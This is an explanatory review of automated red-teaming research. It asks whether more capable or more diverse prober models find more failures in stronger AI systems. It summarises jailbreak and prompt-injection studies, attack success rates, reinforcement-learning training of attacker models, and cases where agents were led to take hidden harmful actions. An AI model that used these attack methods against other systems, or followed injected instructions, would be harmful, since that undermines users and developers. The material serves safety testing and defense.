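# Do Diverse Weaker Models or More Capable Ones Find More Failures in Stronger AI Systems?

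## How one AI model tests another, and what capability and diversity mean here

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave in order to find its weaknesses. In automated red-teaming, one AI model does this to another. People once did nearly all red-teaming by hand, and they still do some of it. But human testers are slow and expensive, while a language model can write hundreds of thousands of test prompts, so developers increasingly use models instead. The model doing the testing may be smaller, older or less capable than the one being tested, and researchers disagree about how much that matters. The question is a practical one because the developer of the most capable system has nothing more capable to test it with.

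Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) ran the first such search at scale in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. Their target was a DeepMind chatbot with 280 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). A copy of the underlying model wrote half a million opening questions, the chatbot replied, and a much smaller classifier flagged 3.7% of the replies as offensive, for a total of 18,444 failures. In an appendix, the team repeated the test with a question-writer one-fortieth the size, and the rate was 4.3%. Size made no visible difference, but the task was easy because only a hand-written prompt steered the chatbot, so the question-writer had no refusal training to overcome.

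Later targets did have such training, and many were more capable than the models testing them. By 2025 researchers were treating red-teaming as a weak-to-strong problem, in which the less capable model does the testing. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) asked how large the capability gap can grow before attacks stop working. Developers meanwhile built dedicated testers. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model the company trained to attack its other models and keeps separate from the ones it deploys. In November 2026 Anthropic presented Anvil, a system based on its Claude models. According to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 (2026), in *Anthropic新AI红客来了！*, Anvil needed 435 requests to find a first substantial leak of a model's reasoning, while human experts needed about 102,200.

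### Prober, target and judge

Each of these tests has three roles. The prober writes a question or prompt meant to make the target, the model under test, fail. Researchers call the prober an attacker when it tries to make the target break safety rules. The judge, which can be another model, a few lines of code or a person, decides whether the target's answer counts as a failure. In most designs, the prober then uses the verdict to choose what to try next.

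*Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base* (Song, Ding and colleagues, 2025) applies a method for finding a model's factual errors to Wikipedia. Suppose a small model uses this method to test a much larger one. In an invented example, the small model receives a paragraph saying that a lighthouse's lamp was first lit in 1871 and replaced in 1902. It writes a multiple-choice question about when the lamp was first lit and stores 1871 as the key. The large model receives the question without the paragraph and picks 1902. A judge compares the answer with the key and finds a mismatch. The question's wording could have caused the mismatch, so the small model rephrases the question several times. The large model keeps picking 1902, and the program records a failure along with the source paragraph. The program then fetches paragraphs on similar subjects, because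 a model's errors tend to cluster.

The small model needed no knowledge of lighthouses, because the paragraph supplied the answer and the prober only had to turn it into a fair question. In the actual study, GPT-4o wrote the questions, and when five students checked 1,000 of them against the source paragraphs, they found every answer key correct. A prober without a reference text has a much harder task, because it must judge the target's answer from its own knowledge.

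### What counts as a failure

To map the gaps in what a model knows or can do, knowledge probing searches for factual questions that the model answers wrongly. A failure is a wrong answer that persists when the question's wording changes.

Jailbreak search looks for prompts that get a model to do what its safety training should make it refuse. The failure is compliance with a harmful request, so the judge has to decide what counts as harmful, which can be hard. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) re-read ten prompts that an earlier study had classified as forbidden political uses of a chatbot. They found that answering one would clearly break the provider's policy, seven were borderline, and two were plainly allowed.

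In prompt-injection testing, the attacker is someone other than the user, and the hostile instructions are in material the model reads while doing a job, such as an email or a web page. The model fails if it follows them against the wishes of its user or developer. The resulting behaviour can be harmless in itself. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) included planted instructions to urge the user to exercise daily. That is good advice for someone who asked about fitness but a failure if the user wanted a train timetable, so a general-purpose detector of bad content cannot judge the result. Instead, they had a model write a separate yes-or-no test for each planted goal. Similarly, each scenario in OpenAI's GPT-Red specifies what the attacker controls and what counts as success. Some tests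 also require concealment. In a public competition reported by Kat He, Arman Zharmagambetov and many colleagues (2026), attackers had to make the agent carry out a harmful action and leave no sign of it in its final reply to the user.

Because of these differences, results from one kind of search apply only partly to another. Safety training gives the target some resistance to jailbreaks and injections. Quiz questions meet no such resistance, so the prober only has to find a gap in the target's knowledge.

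### Attack success rate and the number of attempts

The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which an attack produces the failure sought, within a stated number of attempts. The last condition matters a great deal. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

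A prober that succeeds on 5% of attempts (p = 0.05) has a 1 − 0.95^25, or about 72%, chance of succeeding at least once in 25 attempts (k = 25). Chouldechova and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which p = 0.01 with 392 attempts yields 98%. So a prober with one-fifth the success rate per attempt can score higher if it gets enough attempts.

Their example comes from a published comparison in which a new jailbreak method scored 89% and an older one scored 31%. The new method succeeded on a request if any of 392 responses did, while the older method had only one response per request. Chouldechova and colleagues also tested a small Llama 2 model by giving it undisguised harmful requests 50 times each, and at least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model, with a different judge. Much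 of the success attributed to clever attacks may therefore come from repeated attempts.

The formula assumes that every test case has the same p, but real test cases differ. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, in a setting where the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards. A single injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the figure rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the figure would have passed 99% by the 25th. The likely reason for the gap is that some cases fail easily and others hardly ever do. Suppose 100 test cases have an average single-attempt failure rate of 5%. If each has p = 0.05, about 72 will have failed after 25 attempts on each. If five always fail and the other 95 never do, only five will have failed, no matter how many attempts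 the prober makes. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) therefore proposes running each attack many times to estimate its p separately instead of averaging across attacks.

The judge adds errors of its own. If the true success rate is α, the measured rate will on average be

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real failures that the judge catches and FPR the share of acceptable answers that it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues work through two targets that both truly fail half the time, with a judge that is 80% accurate on each. Because its mistakes lean in different directions on the two, it scores one at 60% and the other at 46%. One precaution is to judge twice. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), which covered 7,826 harmful requests, a panel of three judge models re-examined every apparent success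 and decided by majority.

### General capability and skill at probing

Researchers usually call a prober weak or strong based on its general capability, as measured by benchmark scores. Panfilov and colleagues, for example, use MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam across academic subjects, and define the capability gap as the difference between the prober's score and the target's. Probing skill is narrower and refers to how often a model's prompts expose a failure, for a given target and number of attempts.

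A model's skill at attacking other models does not always match its general capability. Beutel and colleagues used attackers the size of GPT-3.5 against the more capable GPT-4 Turbo. Before any training in attack, their model elicited an unsafe reply about 1% of the time. After reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, a model of the same size did so 96% of the time, though nothing in the training aimed to make it better at exams. A capable model can also score badly as a prober because ordinary safety training may lead it to refuse to write attacks at all. The team therefore started from a model without that training.

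### Three things called diversity

Writers on this subject use "diversity" for at least three properties, and evidence for the value of one is not evidence for the others.

Prober-target difference is how much the prober and the target differ in training, behaviour or mistakes. Two models from the same company, trained on much the same data, differ little in this sense even if one is far larger.

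Group diversity is how much the probers in a set differ in the failures they find. If one prober finds 100 failures and a second finds 90, including 85 that the first also found, the second adds five. A much weaker prober that finds 30 failures, five of which were already known, adds 25. Three nearly identical probers can make a poor group even if each is very different from the target, because they find mostly the same failures.

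Attempt diversity belongs to a single prober and describes how varied its prompts are. It tends to fall as success rises. When Perez and colleagues trained their question-writer by reinforcement learning, its success rate passed 40%, and 78% of its questions contained the same word. Beutel and colleagues measured the trade-off in their jailbreak tests, scoring variety by how far apart the prompts lay in a numerical representation of their meaning:

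| What the training rewarded | Success rate | Variety overall | Variety of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack training | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Success only | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Success on many specific goals, staying close to varied examples | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| The same, plus a style unlike the prober's earlier attempts | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.48 |

Rewarding variety recovered a good part of the lost diversity but made the attacks moderately less successful. The diversity measure is imperfect, as the team noted that one rival method scored fairly well on it with attacks that looked much alike to a human reader. When OpenAI announced the work, it said that automated red-teamers often repeat known strategies or come up with new ones that fail.

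A count of successful attacks can hide a lack of variety. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports an experiment in which researchers in Canada, China and Sweden ran two attack tools against the same small model. One tool collected 7,132 working injections and the other 4,282. The researchers then retrained the model separately on each collection and attacked both versions with methods absent from their training. In the worst case, the version trained on the larger collection failed on 19 of 40 tasks, and the other failed on 11. The test was small, and the team had chosen the tasks because they were known weak spots, but the version trained on the larger collection did worse in three of four set-ups. The researchers attributed this at least partly to repetition, since thousands of entries reworded a few attacks. *AutoPI* (2026) similarly concludes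 that a test that leaves out a whole technique can overstate a system's robustness, however thoroughly it applies the techniques it includes.

### Three views of what makes a prober succeed

One view is that the number of failures a prober finds depends mainly on its capability, so more capable probers find more and a prober much weaker than its target finds few. A second view is that it depends mainly on training and search effort, so a weak model can make up the gap with practice at probing or with enough attempts. A third view is that it depends mainly on difference, so a prober does best when its mistakes are unlike those of the target or of the other probers. Researchers can estimate this difference by comparing which questions two models get wrong.

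These views imply different next steps for a developer whose small prober has made 25 attempts on a larger target and found nothing. If capability matters most, the developer should use a larger prober. If effort matters most, the developer should train the same small model or have it make a thousand attempts. If difference matters most, another small model from an unrelated family might succeed where the first one failed.

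## The view that capability decides

The best evidence that a prober's success depends on its general capability comes from the jailbreak study by Panfilov and colleagues. They tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs, enough to show how the success rate changes as either model becomes more capable.

The pairs covered 29 targets. In each pair, the attacker tried to make the target comply with 50 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection that many jailbreak researchers use. The attacker used four automated methods that imitate how human red-teamers write. It had up to 25 attempts at each request and needed only one to succeed.

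Panfilov and colleagues prepared their attackers so that refusals would not distort the comparison. In *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), a benchmark in which one model attacks another over several turns, the attackers' own refusals limited what they could find.

The first version of the study, *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025), covered more than 500 pairs. The February 2026 revision added more pairs and changed "laws" in the title to "trends".

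### From capability gap to success rate

Panfilov and colleagues take each model's score on the MMLU-Pro exam as a fraction between 0 and 1 and convert it to a logit, the natural logarithm of the odds:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

A score of 0.5 has a logit of 0, with positive logits for higher scores and negative logits for lower ones. The conversion stretches the ends of the scale, so a rise from 0.90 to 0.95, which halves a model's errors, counts for almost four times as much as a rise from 0.50 to 0.55.

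The capability gap is the difference between the two logits:

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score).

It is positive when the attacker is the more capable model and negative when the target is. The team then fits a straight line for each target, with the success rate also on the logit scale:

logit(success rate) = k × gap + b.

The slope k measures how fast success changes with the gap, and the intercept b sets the success rate of an attacker that scores the same as the target. In the study, the median slope is 1.73 and the intercept is −0.79.

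If the attacker and target have equal scores, the gap is 0, so the logit of the success rate equals the intercept, −0.79, and the success rate is 1 / (1 + e^0.79), or about 31%. If the attacker scores 0.62 and the target 0.85, their logits are 0.490 and 1.735, so the gap is −1.245. Multiplying by 1.73 gives −2.154, and adding the intercept gives −2.944, which corresponds to a success rate of about 5%. Out of 50 requests, this attacker would succeed on two or three, while an attacker with the same score as the target would succeed on about 16.

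The study's appendix gives the formula in this form, but its list of fitted values for individual targets sits badly with an intercept of −0.79. For 19 of the 23 targets that are not outliers, the intercept is positive, and the median is about 1.2. One possible explanation is that −0.79 is really the gap at which an attacker succeeds half the time. The intercept would then be 0.79 × 1.73, or about 1.4, which is close to the listed values. The choice makes a large difference to the predictions, as the following calculations for an attacker that scores 0.62 show:

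| Target's score | Success rate if b = −0.79 | Success rate if b = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 68% | 94% |
| 0.62 | 31% | 77% |
| 0.75 | 14% | 54% |
| 0.85 | 5% | 28% |
| 0.90 | 2% | 15% |

In both columns, success falls steeply as the target becomes more capable than the attacker. Moving from an equal target to one at 0.85 divides the odds of success by about 8.6, regardless of the intercept. The claim that a weaker attacker finds almost nothing holds only in the first column. In the second, an attacker well behind its target still succeeds on more than a quarter of the requests, which would be plenty for a developer looking for weaknesses to fix.

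Each pair's result also comes from only 50 requests, so a true success rate of 5% could easily be measured as anything from 0 to 12%. The trend therefore depends on the hundreds of pairs taken together.

### Which capabilities matter

In the study, attackers with higher MMLU-Pro scores succeeded more often, with a correlation above 0.84. Scores on the exam's social-science questions predicted success better than scores on its STEM questions. This is plausible for attacks that imitate human red-teamers, which are mostly persuasion, because the attacker has to guess how the target will interpret a request and change its approach after a refusal. Two models with the same total score could therefore differ as attackers if one did better in psychology and the other in physics.

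Panfilov and colleagues also varied the judge that scores attempts during the search. A more capable judge was better at picking out the prompts that would work, but success over 25 attempts stayed much the same, probably because one working prompt among the 25 counts as a success even if the judge ranked it last. A good judge would still help a tester who can submit only one prompt, but a tester with 25 tries would do better to spend the money on the model that writes the prompts.

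An explanation of why an attack failed can be more useful to an attacker than a score, though. In *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (2026), researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and Capital One had the target's own session diagnose each failed attack, while a separate attacker wrote the next one. This succeeded in 63.2% of cases on a benchmark of agents doing telecom, workflow, customer-management and coding work, well above the other methods the team tried. The diagnoses drew on the target's observations and reasoning, and when the researchers removed the reasoning, success fell by 6% to 17%. An attacker can thus succeed more often with better information about the target, even if it is no more capable.

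### The forecast for human red-teamers

In the formula, a human red-teamer is an attacker whose capability stays fixed while the targets' capability rises. Panfilov and colleagues infer that people may become ineffective as attackers against future models. With an intercept of −0.79, a person who would score 0.90 on the exam would succeed on 31% of requests against a target at 0.90, 11% against one at 0.95 and 2% against one at 0.98. With an intercept of 1.2, the figures would be 77%, 48% and 15%. Human success declines in both cases, but people would remain useful for much longer with the higher intercept.

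Such a forecast is unreliable near the top of the exam scale. A rise from 0.97 to 0.98 is about as large on the logit scale as one from 0.50 to 0.60, yet wrong answers in the key for one question in a hundred could produce it. A person's exam score also leaves out most of what a human red-teamer brings, such as years of practice, colleagues to consult and AI tools. *Adaptive Adversaries* points out that human testers can pursue attacks that AI attackers refuse to try.

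Recent results fit the forecast. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that human red-teaming was close to saturation by autumn 2026 in the Gray Swan Arena, which hosts public prompt injection competitions. When testers reused attacks from the arena on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude, fewer than 1% worked. But a person devising new attacks directly against one of these models might do better. Developers also train new models to resist known kinds of attack, so the low success rate may owe as much to that training as to the models' general capability.

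### Prompt injection against current models

Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind also ran the most direct recent test of whether a more capable attacker does better. They built 100 scenarios in which an agent uses software tools to do a job for a user, and one tool returns a result that contains planted text. The attack succeeds if the agent next calls a particular unrelated tool with the right details. In one scenario, the attacker has to get an agent that is booking a tutoring session to record a blood-pressure reading.

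The planted goals need not be harmful, so to pass, a target has to keep to the user's instructions, not just recognise danger. A short program checks whether the agent made the correct call, which avoids the judge errors that affect jailbreak studies.

Sixteen copies of the attacking model search together in eight teams of two, sharing notes and a ranking of the best attempts so far. The team switched off the protections that normally surround the Gemini models. These are the percentages of scenarios in which each attacker succeeded within 150 tries:

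| Target | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacking | Gemini 3.7 Flash attacking | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking | Gemini 4 Argon attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83 | 87 | 89 | 97 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21 | 18 | 30 | 69 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24 | 23 | 27 | 66 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Kimi K3 | 91 | 91 | 93 | 95 |
| GLM-5.3 | 92 | 93 | 93 | 99 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94 | 93 | 97 | 99 |

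Gemini 4 Argon is the most capable of the four attackers, and it did best against every target. The most important result for the capability view comes from the tests in which Argon was the target. A developer who tested Argon with any of the three Flash models would have found nothing in 150 tries per scenario and might have concluded that it was secure. Argon broke 13% of the scenarios when it attacked a copy of itself, and 34% when the limit rose to 320 tries. OpenAI likewise found that its attackers succeeded more often with more queries.

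Argon's success in that row may be partly due to familiarity, since it was attacking its own copy. But familiarity cannot explain the rows above, where Argon succeeded against Gemini 3.7 Flash in 69% of scenarios, while Gemini 3.7 Flash succeeded against its own copy in only 18%.

The advantage rises unevenly with capability. Averaged over all seven targets, the three Flash models, which differ slightly in capability, succeeded in 58%, 58% and 61% of scenarios, while the much more capable Argon succeeded in 77%. The researchers read through the attacks and found that Argon's copies consulted the shared ranking more often, converged sooner on promising ideas, and were better at rewording an injection so that the target did not detect it.

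A further experiment shows how experience affects weaker and stronger attackers. Before the main tests, the team had compiled a stock of strategies from successful attacks on an older Gemini model. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, this stock raised the success rate of Gemini 3.8 Flash as an attacker from 9% to 27%. It raised the rate of Argon, the stronger attacker, only from 65% to 66%, so the gap between them narrowed from 56 percentage points to 39. The team then let each attacker start with no strategies and save new ones as it succeeded. Both gained 30 points this way, with Gemini 3.8 Flash reaching 39% and Argon 95%, so the gap stayed at 56 points.

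Information about the target helped here too. Gemini 3.8 Flash never broke Argon when Argon's reasoning was hidden, but it succeeded in 8% of scenarios when it could read that reasoning. A developer testing its own system can usually arrange such access, which an outside attacker usually lacks, and can therefore find more failures with a weaker prober.

Kurakin and colleagues suggest that models that are better at prompt injection also tend to be better at other kinds of hacking. They compared five models' success as attackers with their scores on ExploitBench, which tests finding and exploiting software flaws. Argon did best on both, scoring 87.4% on ExploitBench. The pattern is weak among the other four. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench and Kimi K3 only 32.2%, yet they succeeded against Argon about equally often, in 3.1% and 3.3% of scenarios. With only five attackers and Argon far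 ahead, the comparison is mainly between Argon and the other four models.

### Reasoning models as attackers

A second kind of evidence comes from models that differ in one capability. Reasoning models work through a problem step by step before they answer, so an attacker can plan a conversation without the target seeing the plan. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026), in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, gave four reasoning models written instructions to jailbreak nine widely used targets.

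For each of 70 harmful goals, each attacker held a ten-turn conversation with each target. Three judge models scored every reply from 0 to 5, with 5 reserved for detailed guidance a layperson could follow. The researchers also ran a control in which the attacker was DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason in this way. They chose it partly because it seldom refuses.

| Attacker | Share of goals that reached the top harm score | Average harm score of replies |
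|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | 1.845 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 87.14% | 2.192 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.43% | 1.704 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.86% | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (control) | see below | 0.885 |

The control produced the top score in 4 of 900 replies, or 0.4%. This isn't directly comparable with DeepSeek-R1's 90%, which is the share of goals where at least one of 90 replies, from ten turns with each of nine targets, reached the top score. The control's figure counts single replies on a random subset of the goals. Counted by single replies, the four reasoning attackers together had a top-score rate of 2.3% to 7.9%, depending on the subject. DeepSeek-R1's average harm score was also higher, at about twice the control's.

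This supports the capability view. The comparison between the two DeepSeek models is especially useful because DeepSeek built R1 from the same base model as V3, so they differ mainly in their reasoning training. The attackers also succeeded against some targets of their own generation without special training in attacking.

Hagendorff and colleagues go further and describe an "alignment regression", in which each more capable generation of models becomes better at undermining the safeguards of other models. Four attackers and one control are too few to establish such a trend, and the attackers' results did not rise consistently with capability. Qwen3 235B is a large reasoning model, yet its average was lower than the control's. It made two mistakes that a model can make even if it does well on exams. It often told the target which tactics it was about to use, although its instructions forbade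 this, and the target could then refuse. At other times it confused its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak.

Grok 3 Mini had the highest average, despite being the small version of its family, largely because it kept asking for more after the target had complied. DeepSeek-R1 tended to stop then, sometimes because it recognised that the target had complied and refused to continue. Averages over a whole conversation therefore reflect persistence and willingness as well as skill. Panfilov and colleagues removed refusal from their comparison, but these models were used off the shelf and could still refuse.

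The attackers' success also depended partly on their written instructions. An attacker given only a brief order to jailbreak the target did not appear able to succeed. The full instructions included ways of persuading the target, and the attackers mostly used those. Capability may have helped them carry out these methods more than it helped them invent new ones.

### What the gap leaves out

The capability gap relies on a target's exam score as a measure of how hard it is to break, but many targets do not fit this pattern. In the study by Panfilov and colleagues, the early Llama models were more resistant than their modest scores predict, probably because Meta trained them heavily to refuse. The open-weight targets in the Google DeepMind tests were easier to break than their scores predict. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 do well on standard benchmarks, yet even the weakest attacker succeeded in more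 than 90% of the scenarios against them.

The targets in the reasoning-model study varied just as widely. Across all four attackers, Claude 4 Sonnet gave a reply with the top harm score on 2.86% of the goals, and DeepSeek-V3 on 90%. Llama 3.1 70B, which is older and much smaller than DeepSeek-V3, did so on only 32.86%.

Hagendorff and colleagues also tested a defence on ten of the goals. They added a fixed reminder to every message the targets received, telling them to refuse if the conversation had turned towards harm. With DeepSeek-R1 as the attacker, the average harm score fell from 1.844 to 0.855, roughly what the control had achieved against unprotected targets. The reminder cancelled the reasoning attacker's advantage without changing the targets' general capability.

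In the Google DeepMind tests, each Gemini model attacked a copy of itself, so there was no capability gap between attacker and target. The success rates were 83%, 18%, 27% and 13%. A formula with the same intercept for every target would predict the same rate for all four.

The jailbreak study lets the intercept vary by target, which accounts for such differences between targets but limits what the formula can show. A target's capability score is constant along its own line, so subtracting it from the attacker's score only shifts the line sideways. The slope therefore shows that more capable attackers do better against that target, but not that a target becomes safer as it becomes more capable. Testing that would require comparing targets, which differ in the amount and kind of safety training as well as in capability.

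The evidence that the attacker's capability matters is much stronger than the evidence that the target's does. A developer has good reason to expect a more capable prober to find more failures. It has less reason to assume that its next model will be harder to break just because it scores higher on exams, or that a prober with a given score must fail against that model.

Even for attackers, an exam score is only a proxy for skill. It predicts attack skill among models not trained to attack, because the same general abilities help with exams and attacks. Training a model to attack can make the score a poor predictor, as it did for the attackers that Beutel and colleagues trained. The kind of search matters too. Social-science scores were the better guide to persuasive jailbreaks, while Google DeepMind's researchers looked to software hacking as a guide to prompt injection. In *Adaptive Adversaries*,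 the ranking of targets changed from one scenario to the next, although most of the paper's comparisons of leading models involved only five runs.

Finally, Panfilov and colleagues scored their attackers one at a time, so their results don't show whether a developer should add a weaker prober to a stronger one. The reasoning-model study offers slight evidence that this could help: DeepSeek-R1 alone reached the top harm score on 63 of the 70 goals, and the four attackers together reached it on 68. But the four had four times as many conversations, and DeepSeek-R1 might have reached some of the five extra goals itself with as many tries.

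## The view that training and search effort decide

Panfilov and colleagues removed their attackers' refusals but gave them no practice at attacking. According to the second view, general capability is the wrong variable, because a small model that has learned to attack can do better than a far more capable one that hasn't. Effort can also go into search, where the same prober makes more attempts or chooses them better.

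In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) trained an attacker with 7 billion parameters against GPT-4.1 and compared it with a version of GPT-4o that no longer refused harmful requests but had not been trained to attack. In conversations of up to five turns, the small trained model succeeded on 84.5% of HarmBench requests and GPT-4o on 11.5%. Giving GPT-4o a better attack procedure raised its success rate to only 35.5%.

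However, the small model had succeeded on 37% of the requests before any training, so GPT-4o was doing badly for a model of its capability. The retraining that stopped GPT-4o's refusals may have damaged it. The small model's rise from 37% to 84.5% is a more reliable measure of what training adds.

### How a prober learns from its attempts

Most trained probers learn by reinforcement learning. In each round, the prober writes several prompts for one goal, and the judge's score for each of the target's answers is the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the prober's parameters to make it more likely to write prompts like those that scored well. In the simplest design, the target and the judge stay fixed while the prober trains for hundreds of rounds.

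Several of the studies below use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which compares prompts written for the same goal. If prompt i earns reward r_i, its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose the prober writes four prompts and only the last one works, for rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The successful prompt gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58 each, so the update makes it more likely and the others less likely. If the target refuses all four, every reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero. Bullwinkel and colleagues set the advantage to zero in such cases, so the prober learns nothing from the round.

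### Why constant refusal leaves little to learn from

A target with good safety training refuses almost everything an inexperienced prober tries, so most early rounds are wasted. Suppose the prober writes 64 prompts per round and each has an independent 0.1% chance of success. Only about 6% of rounds will contain a success. If the chance per prompt is 10%, nearly every round will contain one. A prober needs some successes to learn how to get more, so models that start with some skill have an advantage.

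The judge can give partial credit, so the prober learns which of two failed prompts came closer. Bullwinkel and colleagues scored answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and also scored the prompts, which gave the prober some feedback even when the target refused. One of their attackers, a reasoning model with 9 billion parameters, started with a success rate near zero because it often refused to write attacks. After training, it succeeded on 71% of HarmBench requests with a single message.

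Partial credit can also mislead. *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs* (Mohammedalamen, Roice and colleagues, 2026) compared graded rewards with pass-or-fail rewards on four small targets. The graded reward measured how closely an answer resembled a known harmful one. It worked slightly better on two Llama models, but pass-or-fail worked much better on a Qwen model, with a success rate of 63.1% against 46.4%. The researchers suggest that graded rewards help when a target refuses often, and hurt when an answer can score high without being a real success.

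Their results without added filters only partly fit this explanation, because the Qwen model had resisted undisguised requests better than the larger Llama model did. The evidence is stronger for targets with separate filters on prompts and answers. These filters block most attempts, and graded rewards did better in every combination of target and filter that the team tried.

Another solution is to start the prober on goals that the target resists less, or on a weaker version of the target, and raise the difficulty as the prober improves. It then succeeds often enough at each stage to learn from the differences between its prompts.

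### Small attackers against larger targets

The best-known result for a small trained attacker comes from Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. In *Automatically Jailbreaking Frontier Language Models with Investigator Agents* (2025), Neil Chowdhury, Sarah Schwettmann and Jacob Steinhardt trained Llama-3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, to elicit dangerous technical information. Its average success rate was 92% against Claude Sonnet 4, 78% against GPT-5-main and 28% against GPT-5-thinking. All three targets were far more capable than the attacker, and the capability-gap curve would predict much lower rates for at least the first two.

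The drop in success from GPT-5-main to GPT-5-thinking shows that the target still mattered after the prober was trained. GPT-5-thinking is a reasoning model, which may help it recognise attacks and apply its safety rules. Even so, a prober that succeeded in 28% of its attempts would be useful to a developer, because a few tries would often expose a weakness.

The Transluce researchers also trained attackers against several targets together. These attackers generally succeeded more broadly than those trained against one target, probably because a prompt that exploits a peculiarity of one model earns little reward from the others.

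Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, tested starting with easier targets. They used an attacker with 9 billion parameters and two targets with 31 billion and 120 billion. The attacker first trained against a version of the target altered so that it rarely refused. Whenever the attacker's average score passed a set level, it moved on to a version that refused more, until it faced the original model.

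The team first trained a separate attacker for each of several harmful requests, choosing requests on which an attacker without reinforcement learning had failed in thousands of attempts. After the curriculum, attackers succeeded in roughly 15% of attempts against the 31-billion-parameter target, 12% when that target reasoned before answering, and 45% against the 120-billion-parameter target. Attackers trained only against the original targets never succeeded against the smaller target and averaged about 4% against the larger.

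These results help to separate the effect of training from that of search. A developer would have found nothing by letting the untrained attacker make thousands of attempts, and a few thousand more might well have found nothing either. A training run cost about $50 and often produced an attacker that succeeded regularly. But some runs against the smaller target produced no successes, so a single failed run is weak evidence that a target is secure.

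In a second experiment, each attacker trained on eight requests and then faced 39 new ones. The team also tried a method that Transluce had introduced, which estimates how close a prompt came to success. It takes harmful answers from an altered target and calculates how likely the original target would have been to give them. These are the average success rates per attempt on the new requests:

| Training method | 31-billion-parameter target | 120-billion-parameter target |
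|---|---|---|
| Original target only | 7.0% | 56.4% |
| Curriculum of targets | 44.2% | 54.3% |
| Transluce's estimated rewards | 60.0% | 62.8% |

The curriculum did no better than ordinary training against the larger target. A likely reason is that the eight requests varied in difficulty, so the attacker could learn a skill on the easy ones and apply it to the hard ones. Transluce's method did best here, although it had almost always failed when the attacker trained on a single request. No training method was best in every setting, so a developer who tried only one could easily underestimate what a small attacker can do.

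The larger target was also easier to break in this experiment, whichever method the attacker used. This may be partly because the judge was the same 120-billion-parameter model, which tended to give its own answers higher scores than other judges did. No human expert checked whether the answers were technically correct, so the success rates only measure whether the judge counted an answer as a success.

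Making the easier versions for the curriculum requires access to the target's parameters. Like access to the target's reasoning, this gives a developer an advantage over outside attackers, unless the target is an open-weight model.

### GPT-Red and training at large scale

The largest published attempt to train an attacker is GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026. OpenAI started from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time. The training used about as much computing power as reinforcement learning for its recent GPT-5 models.

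GPT-Red trained mainly on prompt injection. In each round, a target agent works on an ordinary task, such as searching the web or editing code, and GPT-Red may change one tool result or a few files that the agent will read. It can test drafts on the target before submitting a final attack. It earns a reward if the final attack achieves its assigned goal, but gets nothing if automatic checks find that it broke the rules, for example by changing material that a real attacker couldn't reach.

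In this arrangement, called self-play, the targets train at the same time and earn rewards for resisting the attack and finishing their work. When the targets learn to resist one kind of attack, GPT-Red succeeds less often until it finds another. OpenAI tested saved versions of an attacker from different points in one such run and found that later versions were better at breaking nearly all versions of the target, including old ones. The attacker had therefore kept its earlier skills while learning new ones.

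To test GPT-Red on unfamiliar scenarios, OpenAI recreated a 2025 prompt injection competition with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and human red-teamers in 13%. The comparison with GPT-5.5, which did not have GPT-Red's training, is better evidence of the effect of training because the two models started with the same general capability. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it had a single attempt and could not test drafts. It did much better when it could test drafts on the target, but GPT-Red still succeeded more often with the same tools and number of queries.

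A second test gave two attackers, GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red, ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent. Both could learn from earlier attempts and choose which task to try next. They made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red continued to succeed at harder ones. Extra search did not make up for the training GPT-5.5 lacked, at least in this small test.

How an attacker uses its attempts also matters. In a separate experiment, OpenAI had an untrained attacker either make independent attempts or see the result of each attempt before making the next, with the same number of queries either way. The attacker succeeded more often when it saw the results, and this advantage grew with the number of queries. The formula for independent attempts can therefore understate what a prober will find if it learns from its failures.

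### One target or many

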